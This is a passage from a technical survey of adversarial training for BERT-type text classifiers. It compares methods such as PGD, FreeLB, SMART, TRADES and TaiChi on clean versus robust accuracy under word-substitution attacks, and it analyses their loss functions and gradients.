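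*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used a penalty much like the virtual one, with KL divergence in both directions and shifts of at most 0.00001 per coordinate, plus a second penalty that stops the model's predictions from changing too quickly during training. Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST-2 and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples. On RTE, the adversarial penalty alone also reached 71.2%, but the second penalty alone reached 70.8%, so almost any reasonable way of limiting overfitting seems to help on such a small dataset. SST-2 has 67,000 training examples, so there is much less overfitting to prevent.

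The choice of settings also favoured these results. Miyato and colleagues picked the size of the shift on a validation set, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues list the best combination of step size, maximum shift and number of steps for each GLUE task. Someone who tunes the shift for clean accuracy can always choose one too small to reduce it. None of the three groups measured accuracy under an attack like TextFooler, so their gains are weak evidence of how much clean accuracy a model loses by resisting one.

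### Larger steps on BERT

In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) doubted that such small shifts give much robustness. They trained BERT-base on SST-2 with PGD and with FreeLB, raising the step size from 0.01 to as much as 0.07. As the steps grew, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, until training no longer converged. FreeLB tolerated larger steps than PGD.

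These step sizes aren't comparable across papers. FreeLB originally used a step size of 0.1 for SST-2, larger than any in the sweep, but with only two steps and on RoBERTa-large. Within one set-up, though, the pattern is clear and contradicts the earlier impression that adversarial training improves both clean and robust accuracy in text.

The main SST-2 comparison used a step size of 0.04. The last column gives accuracy on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial examples.

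| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (TextFooler) | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 92.32% | 8.14% | 31.32% |
| FreeLB | 92.20% | 9.98% | 30.13% |
| SMART | 91.78% | 10.45% | 23.54% |
| Flooding-X | 92.32% | 12.60% | 27.00% |
| PGD | 89.11% | 12.96% | 39.13% |
| TRADES | 87.19% | 9.46% | 30.99% |

On 872 sentences, BERT trained with PGD made 28 more mistakes than plain BERT before the TextFooler attack and 42 fewer after it. BERT trained with FreeLB made one more mistake before the attack and 16 fewer after it. Neither model is robust in the ordinary sense, since TextFooler still defeats each one on at least about seven in eight sentences.

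Losing more clean accuracy doesn't reliably bring more robustness. TRADES, a method from image classification, adds to the clean loss a KL divergence between the predictions on clean and shifted inputs. It lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points and raised accuracy under TextFooler by 1.3 points. SMART's loss has nearly the same form but lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, probably because its shifts are much smaller. Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling too low, almost matched PGD under TextFooler and lost no clean accuracy. But it did worse than plain BERT on AdvGLUE, where PGD gained nearly eight points. Flooding-X may mostly hinder attacks that search with the model's own probabilities.

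### The clean loss inside the adversarial loss

To explain the sweep, Zhu, Liu and colleagues split PGD's training loss into two parts. PGD starts from a text's word vectors $x_0$ and takes $k$ steps. Leaving out the limit on the total shift and the rescaling of the gradient, step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \alpha\, g_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at $x_{t-1}$, the point where the step begins. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as a straight slope over a small distance, so the loss after the step is the loss before it plus the step times the slope:

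$$L(x_t) \approx L(x_{t-1}) + \delta_t \cdot g_t$$

Since $g_t = \delta_t/\alpha$, the added part equals $\|\delta_t\|^2/\alpha$. The same replacement works for $L(x_{t-1})$, then for the point before it, and so on back to the original text:

$$L(x_k) \approx L(x_0) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|\delta_t\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second is what the attack adds.

Suppose a review has a clean loss of 0.13, the step size is 0.04, and the gradient is (3, −1) at every step. Each step is then (0.12, −0.04), with a squared length of 0.016. Dividing that by the step size gives a rise in loss of 0.4 per step. After three steps, the PGD loss is 0.13 + 1.2 = 1.33, so about nine tenths of the loss the model trains on comes from the shifts.

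FreeLB averages the loss over the points along the path. The first step contributes to every point and the last step to only one, so the later steps get smaller weights:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}L(x_t) \approx L(x_0) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{k-i+1}{k}\,\|\delta_i\|^2$$

With three steps, FreeLB's weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. They add up to 2, compared with 3 for PGD, and the loss in the example is 0.93. In general, the weights add up to $k$ for PGD and $(k+1)/2$ for FreeLB, while the clean loss has a weight of 1 in both. This fits the finding that PGD is more robust, less accurate on clean text and harder to train. FreeLB's published algorithm has even smaller weights. They add up to 1 for three steps, because it averages over the starting point and the first $k-1$ steps and never trains on the last one.

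The expansion also helps explain the earlier gains. Because $\delta_t = \alpha g_t$, each added term equals $\alpha\|g_t\|^2$, so it penalises a steep loss around the training text. A small penalty keeps the model from fitting its training examples too sharply, but a large one competes with getting the labels right.

The argument assumes small steps, but the damage comes with large ones. Zhu, Liu and colleagues did find that the approximate loss stayed close to the real PGD loss during training on SST-2. Practical versions of PGD also rescale the gradient to a fixed length. Each added term is then $\alpha\|g_t\|$, so the gradient norms keep their weights but are no longer squared. Their claim that one term affects only clean accuracy and the other only robustness is too strong, because both terms depend on the same model parameters.

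### What learned weights change

Their own method replaces the built-in weights with learned ones:

$$L(x_0) + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\|\delta_i\|^2, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $\beta$ sets the balance between the clean and adversarial parts, and the $w_i$ divide the adversarial part among the steps. Training on this formula directly would need second derivatives, because each $\delta_i$ contains a gradient. So the method computes an ordinary loss at one shifted point, $x_0 + \beta\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, where the loss has the same expansion. It adjusts the $w_i$ to raise that loss and the model to lower it.

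On SST-2, the learned weights raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 12.96% to 16.06% for PGD and from 9.98% to 15.69% for FreeLB. They also raised it from 11.93% to 18.46% for TA-VAT, a variant that adapts the shift to each token. Clean accuracy barely changed for PGD (88.99%) or TA-VAT (91.51%) and fell by about half a point for FreeLB. Gains were smaller on IMDB and AG News, and all four TextFooler results for FreeLB and TA-VAT on those datasets fell, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

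The learned weights improved robustness on SST-2 but did not recover the three points of clean accuracy that PGD had lost. This may be because the $w_i$ can only redistribute the adversarial part, while $\beta$ stayed fixed at each method's original value, $k$ for PGD and $(k+1)/2$ for FreeLB. Other values of $\beta$ were left for future work, and nobody has yet tested whether a smaller one would keep the robustness and restore the clean accuracy.

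### The same methods on other texts and models

Zhu, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more datasets. QNLI asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

| Dataset | Average words | FreeLB | PGD | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −5.1 |
| QNLI | 37 | −1.0 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| AG News | 40 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| IMDB | 201 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −2.9 |

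*Change in clean accuracy from plain BERT, in points.*

Text length may explain part of this. If a step has a fixed total size, as in FreeLB, a longer text spreads it over more words, so each word in an average IMDB review would move about 3.4 times less than each word in an SST-2 sentence. But QNLI and AG News texts are almost equally long, and PGD reduced accuracy three times as much on QNLI. A news topic probably depends on many words, while the answer to a question can depend on one. The smaller differences deserve little weight. Plain BERT scored 91.9% on AG News here, more than two points below the results that Li, Jin and Chen and their colleagues published, so the training set-up alone can shift accuracy by more than PGD did.

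Newer pretrained models lost less clean accuracy on SST-2. PGD lowered RoBERTa-base from 95.07% to 94.27% and DeBERTa-v3-base from 95.99% to 95.18%, about 0.8 points each. With learned weights, the losses shrank to 0.1 and 0.2 points, or one and two sentences. According to Zhu, Liu and colleagues, these models can tolerate larger shifts to their word vectors than BERT-base can. One possible explanation is that their word vectors are longer, so a shift of the same size is relatively smaller. Miyato and colleagues normalised their word vectors because a model could otherwise make any fixed shift harmless by lengthening them. Despite this tolerance, RoBERTa without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 6.19%, lower than BERT's.

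*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports the opposite effect for the same method, model and dataset. On IMDB, PGD raised BERT's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 93.2%, and FreeLB raised it to 93.0%. Robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 26.0% with PGD and 29.0% with FreeLB. Different steps and training schedules could easily account for a gap of two points, so knowing only that a model was trained with PGD is not enough to predict the change in clean accuracy.

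Their comparison also contains the largest losses. ASCC, a method that trains against the worst blend of each word and its synonyms, lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 4.3 points and was less robust than FreeLB. Interval training, which Jia and colleagues used to get guarantees against every word swap, lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy by 8.0 points on IMDB and 9.5 on Yahoo! Answers, a ten-topic task. It lowered a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy by 11.5 points on IMDB and 20.4 on Yahoo! Answers, from 74.7% to 54.3%.

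### Training on edited text, and measurements from other tasks

Adversarial data augmentation tends to lower clean accuracy more than embedding-space training does. Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the edited texts, which usually lie further from the originals than slightly shifted vectors do. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) compares both methods on the same classifiers of abusive comments. It reports that, on the Jigsaw dataset, BERT's clean accuracy was 94.96% with one-step embedding-space training and 94.88% without it. Augmentation with one attacked comment for every three clean ones lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 6.1 points and RoBERTa's by 10.9.

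On ToxiGen, a second dataset, the same augmentation raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points for BERT and 0.2 for RoBERTa. The explanation offered is that the ToxiGen models spread their decision over many internal components, so they can learn new patterns without disrupting a critical component. Class balance could also explain the difference between the datasets. The test comments kept their natural, unbalanced mix of classes, and if most are harmless, a model that becomes slightly too likely to label comments toxic will lose accuracy quickly. The augmentation recipe was the same on both datasets, so the distance between edited and original text can't be the only factor.

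The 2026 measurements mostly show small changes in clean accuracy. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, trained five BERT-type models on attacked Arabic tweets, with edits that ranged from added vowel marks to full paraphrases. Clean accuracy fell by roughly 1 to 2 points, or 11 to 22 tweets in a test set of about 1,080, and training took 25% to 40% longer. The accuracy of MARBERT, the strongest of the five, on paraphrased tweets rose from 14% to 62.4%. The estimate of lost clean accuracy is rough because Alajmi and colleagues give only that range, and their results after training still list each model's old clean accuracy. MARBERT's clean accuracy was 99% before training, and it scored 98.9% on tweets with altered conjunctions afterward, so a loss of even one point is unlikely unless the attacked sample was easier than the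 full test set.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) has a better control. Adversarial augmentation adds training examples, which could change accuracy by itself, so the researchers fine-tuned a control model on 2,818 examples plus 761 unaltered copies. They compared it with five models whose 761 extra examples contained attacks. Those models' clean accuracy was 0.0 to 1.9 points below the control's. Every confidence interval for the difference included zero, but the intervals were wide. For the model trained on all four kinds of attack, the interval ran from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.5. These results are consistent with a loss of one or two points, but they don't rule out no loss or one twice as large.

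*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes several kinds of adversarial training as "frequently win-win" for models that score texts instead of classifying them, such as those that rank search results, because the training often improved performance on ordinary inputs as well as robustness. Training on paraphrases, however, improved robustness only weakly and inconsistently. These results apply only loosely to classifiers, because ranking quality is a different measure from clean accuracy and a score can shift slightly without changing which text ranks first.

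Domain-adversarial training is a different technique from adversarial training and uses no attacked text. A second classifier is trained to predict an article's topic from the encoder's vector, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction harder. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help a model recognise how a study was done, for example as a randomised trial, whatever disease the study concerned. The clean F1 score, which combines the precision of the predicted labels with the share of true labels found, rose slightly from 0.668 to 0.671. Robustness also barely changed, with F1 on heavily altered articles rising from 0.573 to 0.576.

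Most of the robustness came from masking, which replaced terms such as disease and drug names with general markers in half the training articles. Masking raised F1 on altered articles to 0.601 and left clean F1 at 0.668. When Ming and colleagues masked every training article, clean F1 fell to 0.661, and F1 on altered articles was also lower than with half masked. Disease names are mostly irrelevant to study design, so a model can rely on them less without losing much accuracy. Sentiment classifiers can't do this as easily, because attacks target the words that decide the label.

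## How does a divergence loss pass robustness from one model to the other?

A label loss trains a model on an attacked text by comparing the model's prediction with the correct class, while a divergence loss compares it with another prediction. In TRADES, the other prediction comes from the same model on the original input, while in TaiChi it comes from a second model on the same attacked text.

### One model, two versions of an input

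Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES for image classifiers. They split robust error, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under the worst permitted change, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels. Boundary error is the share it labels correctly but which are close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to flip the label. In the example of ten reviews, Model A mislabelled one before the attack and six more under it. Its natural error was therefore 10% and its boundary error 60%, which add up to a robust error of 70%.

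Training can't reduce these shares directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. TRADES replaces each with a smooth loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x'} D\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big) \right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean input. The second is the largest KL divergence between the model's prediction on the clean input and its prediction on any permitted altered input $x'$. If the prediction barely changes anywhere in the permitted region, no permitted change can move a correctly labelled input across the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove that a loss of this form is an upper bound on robust error for two-class problems, and they describe the multi-class version as a heuristic.

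Each training step begins with a search for $x'$, which starts from the original input plus a little random noise because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the input itself. Several gradient steps then increase the divergence, and the optimizer updates the weights using both terms of the loss. Only the first term uses the label, so the second can also be used to train on unlabelled inputs.

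The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. But on SST-2, training BERT with TRADES reduced clean accuracy more than it improved robustness.

Papers differ in the order of the two predictions in the divergence. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, put the clean prediction first, as above, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* puts it second. Zhang, Xing and colleagues allow either order. The order matters more with two models because it determines how strongly the loss changes each one.

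TRADES also changes the target for an attacked input. As *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) points out, standard adversarial training uses the correct class with full confidence, while TRADES uses the model's own prediction as a soft label. If the model gives a lukewarm review a 70% chance of being positive, the target for the attacked version is also 70%. This avoids some of the label conflict that concerns Chen and colleagues, but the target is only as good as the model's prediction.

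### Two models and six losses

TaiChi's attacked texts are generated before the main training begins, by the attack on a clean-only model described earlier. Chen and colleagues assume the defender knows which attack program to expect. Each successful edit pairs an original $x$ with an attacked version $x'$ that keeps the same label. TRADES searches for a new $x'$ at every step against the current weights, whereas TaiChi's pairs stay the same and continue to reflect the weaknesses of the clean-only model.

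The main training uses two networks of identical structure, the clean model and the adversarial model. Chen and colleagues call the design "Siamese", which often means that the networks share weights. Here the weights must be separate, because otherwise the two models would always give the same prediction for the same text and the KL losses would be zero. Each model classifies both texts of a pair. $C$ and $A$ are the clean and adversarial models' probabilities for the original text, and $C'$ and $A'$ are those for the attacked text.

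Each network has a label loss on only one kind of text. The clean model learns from $-\log C_y$ and the adversarial model from $-\log A'_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Two KL losses then connect the networks. Chen and colleagues write them with a minus sign in front and the fraction upside down, which amounts to the usual definition:

$$-\sum_k C_k\log\frac{A_k}{C_k} = D(C\,\|\,A) \qquad\qquad -\sum_k A'_k\log\frac{C'_k}{A'_k} = D(A'\,\|\,C')$$

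| | Original text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a label loss | Clean | Adversarial |
| Model without a label loss | Adversarial | Clean |
| KL loss | $D(C\,\Vert\,A)$ | $D(A'\,\Vert\,C')$ |

For each kind of text, the prediction of the model trained on the labels is the first argument of the KL loss. The right-hand column shows how the clean model gains robustness. The adversarial model learns from the label of an attacked review, and the KL loss then pulls the clean model's prediction for that review towards the adversarial model's.

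The KL loss on original text can't pass on robustness in the same way, since it never involves an attacked text. An image experiment by Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, supports this distinction. They added a loss to adversarial training that penalized differences between a model's predictions on two randomly altered copies of each image (cropped or flipped, for example). Applying this loss to the copies before any attack raised clean accuracy from 85.4% to 88.0% but lowered robust accuracy from 55.2% to 53.1%. Applying it after attacking each copy raised clean accuracy to 86.5% and robust accuracy to 56.4%. The loss compared predictions from a single model, so the result applies only loosely to TaiChi's two models, but it suggests that agreement improves robustness mainly on the inputs where the loss enforces it.

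TaiChi's KL losses do not compare $C$ with $C'$, the clean model's predictions for the two versions of a text. Within the clean model, only the contrastive loss links the two versions directly.

### A sign error in the contrastive loss

A contrastive loss is supposed to bring the vectors of matching items together and move those of other items apart. Here the matching items are an original text and its attacked version. With $z_i$ and $z'_i$ as the clean model's vectors for pair $i$ in a batch, the loss is

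$$-\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_i,z'_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(s(z_i,z'_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The adversarial model has the same loss with the two kinds of text exchanged.

Training lowers this loss by raising $s$ for matching pairs and lowering it for the rest, so $s$ has to measure similarity. Chen and colleagues instead define it as the distance $\|u-v\|_2$, which grows as texts become less similar. Take a batch of two pairs with $\tau = 1$, and suppose each original is 1 unit from its own attacked version and 3 units from the other one. The loss should be low here, but the formula gives each text a loss of $3 - 1 = 2$. Swapping the distances would lower it to $-2$. Training on the formula as written would therefore push matching texts such as "perfect performance" and "spotless performance"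 apart, and could do so indefinitely because distances have no upper limit.

The mistake is probably in the paper's formula and not in the experiments. When Chen and colleagues added only the contrastive loss to clean training, the mean squared difference between matching vectors fell from 0.283 to 0.064, so their program must have drawn the pairs together. Putting a minus sign before the distance or replacing it with cosine similarity would correct the formula.

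The loss also treats every other attacked text in the batch as unrelated, whatever its label, though this is less clearly a mistake. In a balanced sentiment dataset, about half of those texts share the review's label, so the loss pushes favourable reviews away from other favourable reviews while the label loss pushes them to the same side of the boundary. The two effects compete, but they are compatible because vectors can be far apart on the same side.

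The full objective adds all six losses without weights, so it has no equivalent of $\lambda$ in TRADES. In the paper, the contrastive losses are sums over the batch, while the other four are averages. With Chen and colleagues' batch size of 16, each text's contrastive loss would count 16 times as much as its label loss, unless the code averages the contrastive losses too.

### How the order affects the gradients

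To see how strongly a KL loss moves each model, one needs its gradient with respect to the logits. Let $Q$ be the probabilities of the model that comes second in $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, and let $\ell_k$ be that model's logits. Only one part of the divergence depends on $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_j P_j\log P_j - \sum_j P_j \log Q_j, \qquad \log Q_j = \ell_j - \log\sum_m e^{\ell_m}$$

The derivative of $\log Q_j$ with respect to $\ell_k$ is $1 - Q_k$ when $j = k$ and $-Q_k$ otherwise. Since the $P_j$ add up to 1,

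$$\frac{\partial D(P\,\|\,Q)}{\partial \ell_k} = Q_k - P_k$$

The second model's gradient is its own probability minus the first model's probability, $P_k$. Cross-entropy training has the same gradient, except that $P_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The first model's gradient is less simple, because $P$ appears both as the weights and inside the logarithm. If $h_k$ are the first model's logits, raising $h_k$ changes $P_k$ at the rate $P_k(1-P_k)$ and every other $P_j$ at the rate $-P_jP_k$. Putting these rates into the sum gives

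$$\frac{\partial D(P\,\|\,Q)}{\partial h_k} = P_k\left(\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k} - D(P\,\|\,Q)\right)$$

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *STEPS*, use both formulas to compare the two orders when a language model learns from a teacher's predictions. If the student gives a class almost no probability and the teacher gives it 20%, placing the student second leaves a pull of nearly 0.2 on that class. Placing the student first makes the pull almost vanish, because the student's tiny probability multiplies it. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, the student-second version raised the log probability of important words by 0.145, compared with 0.078 for the student-first version. The two versions also trained on different parts of the solutions, so the order may not explain the whole difference. The student-second version was more accurate than the student-first version in a model with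 8 billion parameters, but less accurate in one with 1.7 billion.

TaiChi's order suits attacked text, where the clean model often starts out confidently wrong. If the clean model gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and the adversarial model gives it 0.9, then with the clean model second, as in TaiChi, the gradient on the clean model's logit for that class is $0.01 - 0.9 = -0.89$. With the clean model first, the gradient would be only $-0.07$, and the clean model would learn little from the texts it gets most wrong.

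### One attacked review

Consider "spotless performance by xxx", the attacked version of a favourable review. Its label is positive. The clean model gives positive a probability of 0.2, and the adversarial model gives it 0.9. The KL loss for attacked text is

$$D(A'\,\|\,C') = 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.354 - 0.208 \approx 1.15 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.) The clean model comes second, so the gradient on its positive logit is

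$$0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$$

Training moves a logit against its gradient, so this loss raises the clean model's positive logit and lowers its negative one by the same amount. The clean model moves towards the correct answer without receiving the text's label.

The adversarial model comes first, and the gradient on its positive logit is

$$0.9\left(\log\frac{0.9}{0.2} - 1.146\right) \approx 0.9 \times 0.358 \approx +0.32$$

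This gradient is positive, so the loss lowers the adversarial model's positive logit and moves the model towards the wrong answer. The model's label loss pushes the other way, but its gradient is only $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ because the model is already nearly right. The two gradients sum to $+0.22$. If one training step could subtract these gradients from the logits directly, the clean model would go from 0.20 to 0.50 and the adversarial model from 0.90 to 0.85. Real steps change shared weights and are far smaller, but they start in the same directions.

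The drag on the adversarial model increases as the clean model becomes more confident in its mistake.

| Clean model's probability for positive | KL loss | Gradient on clean model | Gradient on adversarial model, KL loss | With label loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | −0.70 | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | −0.89 | +0.61 | +0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 7.96 | −0.90 | +1.03 | +0.93 |

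*Gradients on the positive logit when the adversarial model gives positive a probability of 0.9.*

The loss's gradient on the clean model is at most 0.9, while its gradient on the adversarial model has no limit. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about language models. The gradient for the second model in the divergence is a difference of two probabilities, so it stays between −1 and 1, but the gradient for the first contains a log ratio that can grow without bound.

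If both models could freely change their predictions for this review, the clean model would drag the adversarial model down only temporarily. The KL loss is zero when the models agree, and the adversarial model's label loss is zero only when it gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so the two losses together are lowest when both models give it that probability. But the clean model's weights also have to work for every other text. If that kept its probability at 0.2 on this review, the adversarial model's would settle at about 0.58, where the pulls of its label loss and the KL loss balance. The adversarial model would still classify the review correctly, but with little confidence to pass on to the clean model.

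On original text, the clean model corrects the adversarial one. Suppose the clean model gives an ordinary favourable review a probability of 0.95 of being positive, while the adversarial model, which has no label loss on such texts, gives it 0.3. The KL loss $D(C\,\|\,A)$ puts a gradient of $-0.65$ on the adversarial model's positive logit, which corrects it. It also puts a gradient of $+0.18$ on the clean model's positive logit, which outweighs the $-0.05$ from that model's label loss. The adversarial model's mistake therefore makes the clean model less sure of a review it had classified correctly. This may account for part of the roughly one point of clean accuracy that TaiChi loses on SST-2.

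### Stopping the gradient

A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing gradients. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues write it as $\text{sg}(\cdot)$ and apply it to their teacher's predictions. In TaiChi it would turn the two KL losses into

$$D\big(\text{sg}(C)\,\|\,A\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D\big(\text{sg}(A')\,\|\,C'\big)$$

On the attacked review, the clean model's gradient would remain $-0.7$, and the adversarial model's would fall from $+0.32$ to zero. On the ordinary review, the clean model's gradient would also fall from $+0.18$ to zero.

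Chen and colleagues mention no stop-gradient. They train both models on the sum of the KL losses and the other losses, so in an implementation that follows the paper, each KL loss would update both models. Their released code may differ from the paper here, as it probably does for the contrastive loss.

*Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017), an earlier method for training two networks together, instead gives each network its own total loss and updates the networks in turn. Each total loss is the sum of a label loss and a KL loss that takes that network's prediction as its second argument. Each update changes only one network and treats the other's predictions as constants, but each network still learns from the other on every input. On the attacked review, the adversarial model would receive a gradient of $0.9 - 0.2 = +0.7$, more than twice as large as in TaiChi. To protect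 the adversarial model, the designer has to stop its gradient on attacked text and also leave out any KL loss in the opposite direction.

The best evidence on whether such protection helps comes from images. Waseda and colleagues trained a single network with an agreement loss, which draws together the network's internal vectors for a clean image and an attacked one. They split this loss into a "purification" half, which moves the attacked vector towards the clean one, and a "corruption" half, which moves the clean vector towards the attacked one. With both halves, the agreement loss and the label losses pushed more than 40% of the network's parameters in opposing directions. The corruption half alone produced strong conflict, and removing it with a stop-gradient on the clean vector greatly reduced the conflict.

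Reducing conflict did not always improve results. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the stop-gradient alone lowered clean accuracy from 82.9% to 82.5%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong image attacks, from 46.5% to 45.2%. When the network also had separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy from 84.4% to 85.5% and robust accuracy from 48.0% to 49.3%. Waseda and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made both changes to a version of TRADES. The stop-gradient raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 85.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 49.0% to 48.6%.

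These results don't transfer neatly to TaiChi. They involve a type of normalisation layer that BERT lacks. Waseda and colleagues also found that a plain agreement loss worked better with separate networks for clean and attacked images, and they suggest that the separation acts somewhat like a stop-gradient. TaiChi already has separate networks, so it may have less to gain. In a single network, the clean image's vector needs protection because it is the reliable one, but on TaiChi's attacked texts the adversarial model's vector does, because that model has the labels.

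There is also an argument against using a stop-gradient. If the adversarial model becomes certain of the correct class, $D(A'\,\|\,C')$ turns into $-\log C'_y$, which is the loss that adversarial data augmentation applies to an attacked text. The clean model would then be training, through a second network, on the hard labels that Chen and colleagues set out to avoid. A stop-gradient makes this more likely because the clean model could no longer pull the adversarial model's confidence down. That pull is useful when an edit has reversed the meaning of a review, since it keeps the target soft, but it weakens a correct training signal when the edit has kept the meaning. Comparing TaiChi with and without the stop-gradient would show which effect is larger, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

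### Agreement without correctness

A KL loss is zero whenever two predictions match, including when both are wrong. If the clean and adversarial models both gave the attacked review a probability of 0.2 for positive, the KL loss would have zero gradient for both models. Only the adversarial model's label loss, with a gradient of $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, would start to move the pair towards the right answer.

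Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an extreme case for a single model. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct class alternates between negative and positive in intervals of width $\epsilon$. The attacker can move any input by up to $\epsilon$.

| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes exactly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

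The second classifier gives the same answer for every input and its attacked version, so its divergence term is zero, but it is no more accurate than guessing. TRADES tends towards this classifier as the weight $1/\lambda$ grows.

Real networks show a milder form of the problem. Waseda and colleagues measured the similarity between a network's vectors for clean and attacked images, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Training with their plain agreement loss gave a similarity of 0.9985, the highest of all the methods they compared, with 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.5% robust accuracy. Training the robust network alongside a separate clean one gave a similarity of only 0.924, but clean accuracy rose to 85.0% and robust accuracy to 48.9%. Beyond some point, the plain loss seems to have increased agreement by discarding information that the network needed to distinguish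 the classes.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues explain that two untrained networks can learn from each other without drifting into "groupthink" because each learns mainly from its own label loss. Both soon predict the correct class on the training images, and they then learn from the different probabilities they give the other classes. SST-2 has only two classes, so the networks have no set of other classes to compare and can exchange only their degree of confidence.

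TaiChi has a weaker safeguard, because only one of its models is trained with labels on each kind of text. On attacked text, the clean model depends entirely on the adversarial model, whose labels come from the original reviews and don't always fit the edited ones. If an attack changes "funny" to "laughable" and the label stays positive, the adversarial model learns the wrong answer, and the KL loss passes that answer to the clean model just as it would a correct one.

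The KL losses can also pass the two-class shortcut of reversing the original classifier's answers from one model to the other. The KL loss on original text discourages reversing every answer, because it pulls the adversarial model towards the clean model's answers on ordinary reviews. But it would not penalize reversing the answer only when the wording looks like an attack program produced it. Two models that both followed this narrower rule would have low label losses and agree on every training text, but they could mislabel a genuine review whose author happened to choose unusual words.

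## What did the experiments with a fused clean model show?

TaiChi's deployed model resisted attacks better than plain BERT and lost less than one point of clean accuracy, but most attacks on it still succeeded. On SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.7%, while robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 7.1% to 20.3%.

### Set-up and main results

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs separately on SST-2, AG News, and TREC, a set of short questions sorted into six types. Their version of SST-2 has about 6,900 training sentences, roughly a tenth as many as the GLUE version. They attacked 1,000 random test texts each from SST-2 and AG News, and all 500 test questions from TREC.

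The experiments compared the fused model with plain BERT, adversarial data augmentation and four kinds of embedding-space training (PGD, FreeLB, SMART and single-step FGSM), all with their original default settings. Augmentation is the fairest comparison because, like the fused model, it trained on texts from the attack program used in the test, while the embedding-space methods did not.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | DeepWordBug | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger |
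|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Plain BERT | 92.6 | 21.1 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 37.3 |
| | Augmentation | 90.8 | 22.5 | 28.9 | 17.3 | 38.1 |
| | Best rival | 92.6 | 26.5 | 28.9 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| | TaiChi | 91.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 20.3 | 51.0 |
| TREC | Plain BERT | 94.6 | 42.6 | 53.4 | 42.2 | 64.8 |
| | Augmentation | 91.9 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 40.4 | 72.4 |
| | Best rival | 95.4 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 46.4 | 72.4 |
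| | TaiChi | 93.9 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 51.8 | 75.2 |
| AG News | Plain BERT | 94.4 | 15.7 | 25.5 | 10.0 | 31.5 |
| | Augmentation | 92.9 | 45.4 | 48.9 | 35.9 | 24.1 |
| | Best rival | 94.4 | 45.4 | 58.0 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
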